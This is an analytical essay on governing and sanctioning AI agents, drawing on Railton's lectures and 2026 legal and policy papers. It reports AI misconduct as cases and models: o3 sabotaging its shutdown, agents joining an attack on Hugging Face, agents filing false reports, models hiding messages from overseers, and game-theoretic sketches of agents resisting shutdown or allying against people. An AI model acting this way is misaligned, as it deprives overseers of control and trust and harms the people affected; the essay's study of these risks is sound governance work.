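The philosopher Peter Railton puts more weight on what agents care about than on what they fear. He set out his argument in the Uehiro Lectures at Oxford on 9, 16 and 23 May 2022 (University of Oxford, *2022 Lectures*). His main concern is the partly intelligent systems that people already use, for example to drive cars, rather than superintelligence (Kiener 2022, *Peter Railton’s Uehiro Lectures 2022*).

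In the second lecture, Railton (2022) asks how people could manage the risks of AI without central control over every system, which he thinks they are unlikely to have and probably should not want. He hopes the machines themselves can help. An agent would have to notice harm and unfairness and respond appropriately, but it would not have to be conscious or feel guilt. It would also need some independence from its users, since anyone could misuse an agent that followed every instruction. Railton compares this independence to that of young children, who by age three or four will resist an adult's instruction to harm someone or treat them unfairly.

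In his third lecture, Railton contrasts purely self-interested agents with "reasonable" ones, a distinction he draws from Hobbes and Hume. Self-interested players never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. A reasonable agent makes the first cooperative move without any guarantee, returns cooperation when it receives it, and forgives a player who is ready to change. Railton finds these rules in Hobbes's laws of nature. He argues that this kind of cooperation must come before any authority that could enforce it, because people must already cooperate to set up a government.

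Railton's main example is traffic. If every self-driving car tries to go first at a junction, they block one another. A car that gives way may never meet the other car again, but it helps maintain a practice that benefits it at other junctions. Railton points to busy crossings in Vietnam, where streams of motorbikes, cars and pedestrians pass through one another without lanes or traffic lights.

Traffic is a fairly easy case, however, because both drivers lose in a collision, so even a selfish one has a reason to yield. A selfish player in a single prisoner's dilemma has no such reason to cooperate. Railton's solution therefore needs agents that already value cooperation, and he proposes to build them that way. He would give them many overlapping motives, such as wanting to help strangers, return favours and be treated as trustworthy, so that cooperation survives if one motive fails. He would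 also have regulators inspect and license the agents. He expects some developers to cheat, but thinks enough reliable agents could sustain trust.

In an interview about the lectures, Devolder and Railton discuss a fleet of automated fishing boats. Railton says that boats programmed to value only their own catch will overfish, as people do, but that boats which also give some weight to the others' goals can learn to fish sustainably. Suppose a boat can catch ten extra tons today, but doing so will reduce the later catch of four other boats by five tons each. The group loses ten tons overall, and the boat will hold back if it values a ton of the others' catch at more than half a ton of its own. The experiments by Huang and colleagues support the idea that giving weight to others helps, since groups of agents with prosocial instructions kept a simulated lake alive longer than selfish groups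 did. But Railton's claim about selfish boats is too strong, because patient ones may preserve the stock for their own future use. And boats programmed to value only the fleet's catch might still ruin the fishing for people on the coast.

Railton also suggests that machines could share ratings of one another, as passengers and drivers do on ride-hailing services. Other cars would stop making room for a car known for cutting in. Since all the cars benefit from accurate ratings, they would have a reason to expose false ones. But an individual car may still gain from a false rating. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, some agents filed false reports to remove competitors.

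A bad reputation also hurts a strong agent less. A driver with poor ratings loses passengers to other drivers, but a company that owns every car in a city keeps its passengers whatever they think of it. The company earns almost as much when it is punished as when it cooperates, so the punishment would deter it only if it gave future payoffs nearly as much weight as present ones.

### Power over people and power over other machines

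Railton proposes a large and varied community of people and AIs as a guard against a dominant machine. He expects the first superintelligence to be such a community, like the scientific community but much larger. Its members would have their own reasons to stop any one of them from taking over, because a dominant machine could prevent the rest from achieving their goals. In the interview, Railton compares them to citizens who watch for would-be dictators, and says machines might recognise the danger sooner than people would. He acknowledges that nobody can guarantee success.

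The community has to be varied. A dominant machine could divide itself into many agents, but Railton argues that they would lack the range of knowledge and approaches that independent agents have. His community could have the same weakness if most of its members ran on a few models. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single model.

If one member became dominant anyway, Railton hopes it would keep the cooperative motives it started with, since agents have reason to preserve their goals. By the same reasoning, a machine that started out indifferent to people would stay indifferent, so it is very important to get the original motives right. Hobbes hoped that an all-powerful sovereign would see that arbitrary rule weakens his own country. As Railton observes, sovereigns ignored this advice and impoverished their realms. Their record is evidence against Thompson's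 expectation that a dominant machine would rule as a rational autocrat, unless machines are better than kings at judging their long-term interests.

Even a dominant machine may depend on other machines. Thompson cites a 2018 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, who argued that a paperclip-making AI might decide not to seize all resources because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs that it might not be able to control. Thompson excludes this restraint from his own model by assuming that the machine is strong enough to control the other AIs.

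A machine could therefore be too strong for people to punish and still have reason to fear its peers. But its peers may care only about how it treats them. Suppose a machine takes ten units from people, and each of the other machines loses one unit of trade as a result. If each would lose two units by punishing it, they will let it go unpunished. They might well punish it for taking the same amount from another machine, since any of them could be the next victim. Machines could then have strict rules against stealing from one another but no rules against stealing from people.

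People might still have some influence if the machines were rivals. Suppose two hostile machines each have a strength of 45 and people have a strength of 10. Neither machine can overpower the other alone, but either could do so with people's help, so both have a reason to treat people well. If there are three machines with a strength of 30 each, any two of them outweigh the third machine and people combined, by 60 to 40, so people's support makes no difference. In either case, the machines could also unite against people and outweigh them by 90 to 10.

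Members of such an alliance, like members of a cartel, might gain by betraying it. Suppose four machines plan to seize resources worth 100 from people and divide them equally. If the plan has an even chance of success, each machine's expected share is 12.5, so people could offer 15 to a machine that exposed the plan and keep the other 85. Even if the plan were certain to succeed without an informer, an offer of slightly more than 25 would be enough. But the informer would have to trust people to pay it and protect it from the other three, which becomes harder as people grow weaker. Current AI agents also rarely report one another, even when they have little to lose by doing so.

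Hume described such an alliance among men. He thought that men in every country were strong enough, when united, to keep women in subjection, but that women could usually break up the alliance by influencing individual men. People facing an alliance of machines would similarly need some of the machines to care about them, or to depend on them for something the other machines could not supply.

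## Whether the law can sanction a machine agent

Even an AI agent with little power can escape punishment. Fines, prison and disgrace work on people because people own things, want to be free and care what others think, but an agent may own nothing and care about neither freedom nor reputation. *Governing AI Agents* adds that monitoring and enforcement may fail when agents make decisions that nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no person can match.

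DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the run to finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but that would hide the original fault. A scientist tempted to do this would know that it could harm their career. The agent has no career, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions responsible for it. DeBardeleben calls this accountability asymmetry.

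Retraining a model after an offence may change what it does later, but Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that developers do not systematically retrain models on the legal consequences of the models' actions. A fine therefore affects an agent's next decision only if someone responds by retraining the agent, giving it a new instruction or tightening its limits.

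### Which agent did it

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist. According to the logs, one of the copies approved the connection, but nobody claims that copy.

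Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean tracing an act to a human, and "thick" identity to mean picking out a lasting unit with coherent goals of its own. A court would need to establish thick identity to deter the agent itself. This is harder because an agent can split into a swarm, have its parts replaced one by one, or make copies that later diverge. Also, nobody can yet read an agent's goals from the billions of numbers that make up its model.

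They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything and give her own savings to Betty. A court would then have to punish both twins to deter either.

Copies of an agent that share a goal are like the second pair of twins. Suppose ten copies hold 5 units each, and one can gain 20 for the group by breaking the law, with an even chance of getting caught. Only a fine above 40 would deter this. If the offending copy passes its gain to the others, a court that treats it as a separate agent can take only the 5 it holds, while a court that treats all ten as one agent can take at least 50.

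It is unclear which unit current models care about, if any. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model. Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the sentence about the only copy may also have led the models to imitate stories about machines that fight for survival.

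A developer can also defeat a sanction by changing the agent after it has been caught, even if the agent cares about being sanctioned. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a platform that penalises "Model A", whose developer then shifts its parameters by 1 per cent and releases it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. There is no agreed threshold for how much a model must change before it counts as new.

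### Liability for the principal

Current law avoids these puzzles by holding people and companies responsible. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statements, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

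The threat of liability can influence an agent's conduct indirectly, since a company decides whether to use an agent and how much authority to give it. Arbel and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They argue that if a Walmart employee committed murder for private reasons, it would be perverse to hold only Walmart liable, because the employee knows the plan and can easily abandon it. An agent's owner is in a similar position to Walmart, since checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves. They say liability does not deter harm that an owner could not practicably have prevented.

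That goes too far, because an owner can always decide not to use the agent. Suppose an agent earns its owner 50 a year but has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000, which no precaution can prevent. An owner liable only for negligence will use the agent, but an owner liable for all harm regardless of fault (strict liability) expects to pay 100 and will not use it.

Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage owners from using agents unless they can manage and insure the risk. In this example the owner should be discouraged, because the agent does more harm than good. A more serious weakness is that an owner can't pay more than it has. If the company that runs the agent is worth only 200, it expects to pay only 20, so it will still use the agent.

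### A company run by agents

Arbel and colleagues also propose giving the agents themselves something to lose, through the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a company that people own but AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its human owners would have to disclose who they are, which solves the problem of thin identity.

Agents would act for the A-corp by using a cryptographic key, a secret code that proves an action is authorised. The agent with the main key could give other agents limited permissions, such as permission to inspect network settings without changing them or to spend up to 100 dollars. A bank would check the permission without having to work out whether it was dealing with the same agent as the day before. Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials would legally count as the A-corp's own act.

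Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from this arrangement. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal. The agents in charge of an A-corp would therefore share control only with agents that have the same goals, because others might waste or steal its assets. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and each survivor would behave much like a single agent with coherent goals. A court could then deter an A-corp by taking its assets, even if none of its agents cared about the law.

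This would solve the problem of the ten copies if they all belonged to one A-corp, because a court could take everything they held. But the A-corp must still own more than 40. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners risk only what they have invested. Owners could therefore pay out profits and leave little to seize. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital, and that lawmakers could extend this liability.

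The argument that competition favours lawful A-corps also depends on good detection, because an A-corp that breaks the law without getting caught has more to spend than its honest rivals. Agents may value their assets only while they have work left to do, so a threat to take computing power would do little to deter one that is about to stop running.

Property also lets agents do more. AI safety researchers usually treat an agent's tendency to acquire resources as a danger, while Arbel and colleagues think it gives the law leverage over the agent. Both can be right, since an A-corp rich enough to be deterred by a fine can also afford more copies of its agents. Arbel and colleagues mention that the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses because he thought they would be useful mostly for crime.

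Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models react to changing legal penalties, to persuade sceptics that agents respond to incentives. A simulation like this can show that models take a penalty into account when they know about it, but not that a deployed agent would learn of a judgment against its A-corp in time to change its behaviour.

### Disabling an agent

If a penalty doesn't deter an agent, a platform can still restrict what the agent can do. Idowu and colleagues suggest cutting off its communication channels, shared memory or tools. A platform could also exclude it in stages, first limiting its partners and watching it more closely, then suspending it, and finally banning it permanently.

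Copies are the main difficulty for legal sanctions too. Blycha and colleagues propose a public register in which every agent has an entry linked to a responsible person or company. If a registered agent created another, the new agent would need its own entry, and its permissions could never exceed its creator's. Cancelling the creator's permissions would also cancel its descendants' permissions. But someone could run an openly available model on private hardware and copy it without registering anything. Other agents could then only refuse to deal with the copies.

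Disabling the whole model would stop more copies, but would also affect people who had nothing to do with the offence. DeBardeleben describes how the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. The government was not punishing the models for anything they had done, but a court that ordered a company to switch off a popular model would cause similar disruption.

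### Agents built to obey the law

Developers could instead try to build agents that obey the law whether or not anyone would punish them. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 article on designing such agents, *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and others. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) discusses a broader aim, legal alignment, which also includes respect for the values that keep legal institutions legitimate.

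Kolt gives the example of a founder who leaves a start-up's work to three agents. One collects data from websites, one searches patents for product ideas, and one writes forecasts for investors. They could breach the websites' terms, infringe patents or commit fraud without the founder's knowledge. None of them is a legal person, but in practice each will either comply with the law or break it.

Copying is less of a problem for this approach, because a copy of a law-abiding agent should be law-abiding too. No court has to find the offender or know what it values. The approach also restrains agents whose principals would profit from a crime. For example, if two companies sign a contract, each would have less reason to worry that the other's agents will find an illegal way around it.

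But knowing the law does not make an agent follow it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. Blycha and colleagues add that an agent may know a lot of law without knowing whose authority it has or which contract applies. An agent can also cause harm while obeying the law. Competition law mainly prohibits agreements, so an agent might legally keep prices high by watching its rivals. Kolt notes that agents may come to help write and interpret the rules that govern them.

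A separate check before each action would reduce reliance on the agent's judgement. In Blycha and colleagues' design, a program compares the proposed action with machine-readable contracts and rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to someone else. DeBardeleben likewise argues that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve it. If an agent proposes 20 illegal acts in 1,000 decisions and an independent checker misses one in ten, two get through. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes and so catch far fewer.

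### Whether fear of punishment would teach evasion

DeBardeleben accepts that future agents might care about continuing to operate, and that penalties might then deter them. But he warns that such agents might also resist shutdown or hide defects to keep their authority. Trying to recreate punishment for machines could therefore turn a problem of delegating authority into one of agents evading control.

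However, a penalty can deter an agent only if the agent's choices depend on their consequences. Arbel and colleagues argue that this doesn't require fear. Agents already change their methods when a tool fails or becomes too slow, and a fine that gets in the way of their task should have a similar effect. This only partly answers DeBardeleben, because such an agent would still have a reason to hide the offence.

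A penalty can deter an offence or provoke resistance, depending on its size and the agent's abilities. Suppose an agent can gain 10 from an offence and has an even chance of being caught and facing shutdown. It will obey if it would lose more than 20 by being shut down. Once caught, it can try to resist, which would lose it 10 and have a one in four chance of success. It will do so if it would lose more than 40 by being shut down. A loss between 20 and 40 therefore deters the offence without provoking resistance. If the agent becomes good enough to succeed half the time, it will resist whenever the loss is above 20, so any loss large enough to deter the offence will also provoke resistance.

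DeBardeleben's objection therefore applies most strongly to shutting down capable agents as punishment. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because they might try to avoid shutdown. If the promise makes shutdown less bad for a model, it gives the model less reason to resist but also makes shutdown a weaker deterrent. Arbel and colleagues add that the promise will work only if the weights are what the agent wants to preserve.

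### Fines, informers and audits against cartels

In cartel cases, the law combines several sanctions against people. Idowu and colleagues describe a group of truck manufacturers that the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. One of them, MAN, revealed the cartel and escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. In Australia, the former heads of two waste companies that had fixed prices received personal fines and five-year bans from managing corporations.

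Fines could take the form of negative rewards for agents that are still learning. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment by Chica and others with Q-learning programs that set prices for platforms. The researchers added a penalty to the learning formula for prices above the market average, and as they increased it, collusion fell almost to zero. The researchers could change the formula themselves, but a court that fines a company has to rely on the company to change it.

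Immunity for the first informer, known as leniency, works by turning the members of a cartel against one another. Idowu and colleagues would give immunity to the first agent that reports and hands over its records, and smaller reductions to later ones. Suppose two agents each gain 10 a round from collusion, and a regulator has a 20 per cent chance of discovering it and fining each of them 30. If only one agent reports, it keeps its 10 and the other pays the fine. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, and the second pays in full. These are the average payoffs, with the row agent's first:

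| | Other stays silent | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays silent** | 4, 4 | −20, 10 |
| **Reports** | 10, −20 | −5, −5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which reporting is the dominant strategy, so the cartel collapses if there is only one round. Over many rounds it may survive. If a report ends the cartel but a fine does not, an agent compares a payoff of 10 now with 4 in every round, and stays silent if its discount factor is at least 0.6.

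Leniency fails completely if the two agents share a goal or an owner, because they then care about their total, which is 8 if both stay silent and −10 if either reports. Even agents with separate goals may not report, since most models in Ozer and colleagues' experiment rarely told the user about a teammate's cheating. Idowu and colleagues think leniency would be especially effective against tacit collusion. That is doubtful, because agents that settled on high prices without an agreement may have nothing to reveal beyond what a regulator can already see in the prices.

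Audits don't depend on informers. Regulators of electricity markets, for example, look for bids that are unusually close together or for several producers holding back supply at once, then investigate suspicious cases in depth. The investigation is essential because collusion is uncommon. If 20 of 1,000 markets have collusion, and a statistical test flags 80 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest, it will flag 16 markets with collusion and 49 without it.

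Agents may leave more detailed records than people do, which should help with the second step. But Idowu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models hid messages in ordinary text so that an overseer could not detect them. Even a full record may not show whether an agent meant to collude or had found that high prices were profitable. Regulators who punish every sign of coordination could also discourage useful cooperation.

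Regulators can avoid the question of blame by changing the market. When container shipping companies appeared to be signalling price rises through public announcements, the European Commission made them stop publishing such plans instead of fining them. A similar rule could work equally well on agents, because it removes information they need to coordinate and doesn't require them to value anything.

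### Narrowing an offender's standing

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed a sanction that an agent's trading partners would apply, as part of a larger design for registering agents and checking their actions. An agent that saw another break a rule would report it. Once the system had verified the breach, each partner would reduce the offender's standing, meaning what that partner allows it to do, in proportion to the breach. The partners would restore the offender's standing once it had made up for the breach.

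Blycha and colleagues modelled this on the Mbuti hunters who shunned Cephu for cheating and welcomed him back the same night. They are most interested in the fact that people of low status, including a youth who refused Cephu a seat, could take part in punishing an accomplished hunter. The equivalent would be a minor agent that refuses a request from the agent directing it, or records its disapproval. They acknowledge that Turnbull, who recorded the episode, has been criticised for idealising the Mbuti.

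Blycha and colleagues also admit that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct. Any effect could differ between an agent that directs others, a helper created for a single task and another company's agent. They want to test these cases in simulations and measure how often agents file false reports or conspire to do so.

Narrowing an agent's standing could protect others even if disapproval had no effect on it. An agent that could spend 10,000 dollars without approval can do less damage per transaction once its partners accept only 1,000 at a time. The offer to restore its standing gives its principal a reason to repair the harm. The register would also make it harder to start again under a new name, because a new agent would need an entry linked to a responsible person or company.

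The sanction works, however, only if the partners apply it. If nine out of ten refuse large orders from an offender, the tenth can take all of them, and even partners who approve of the sanction may prefer to leave it to others. Contracts that oblige every partner to apply it, backed by a check before each transaction, could prevent this among registered agents, but they would not bind partners outside the register.
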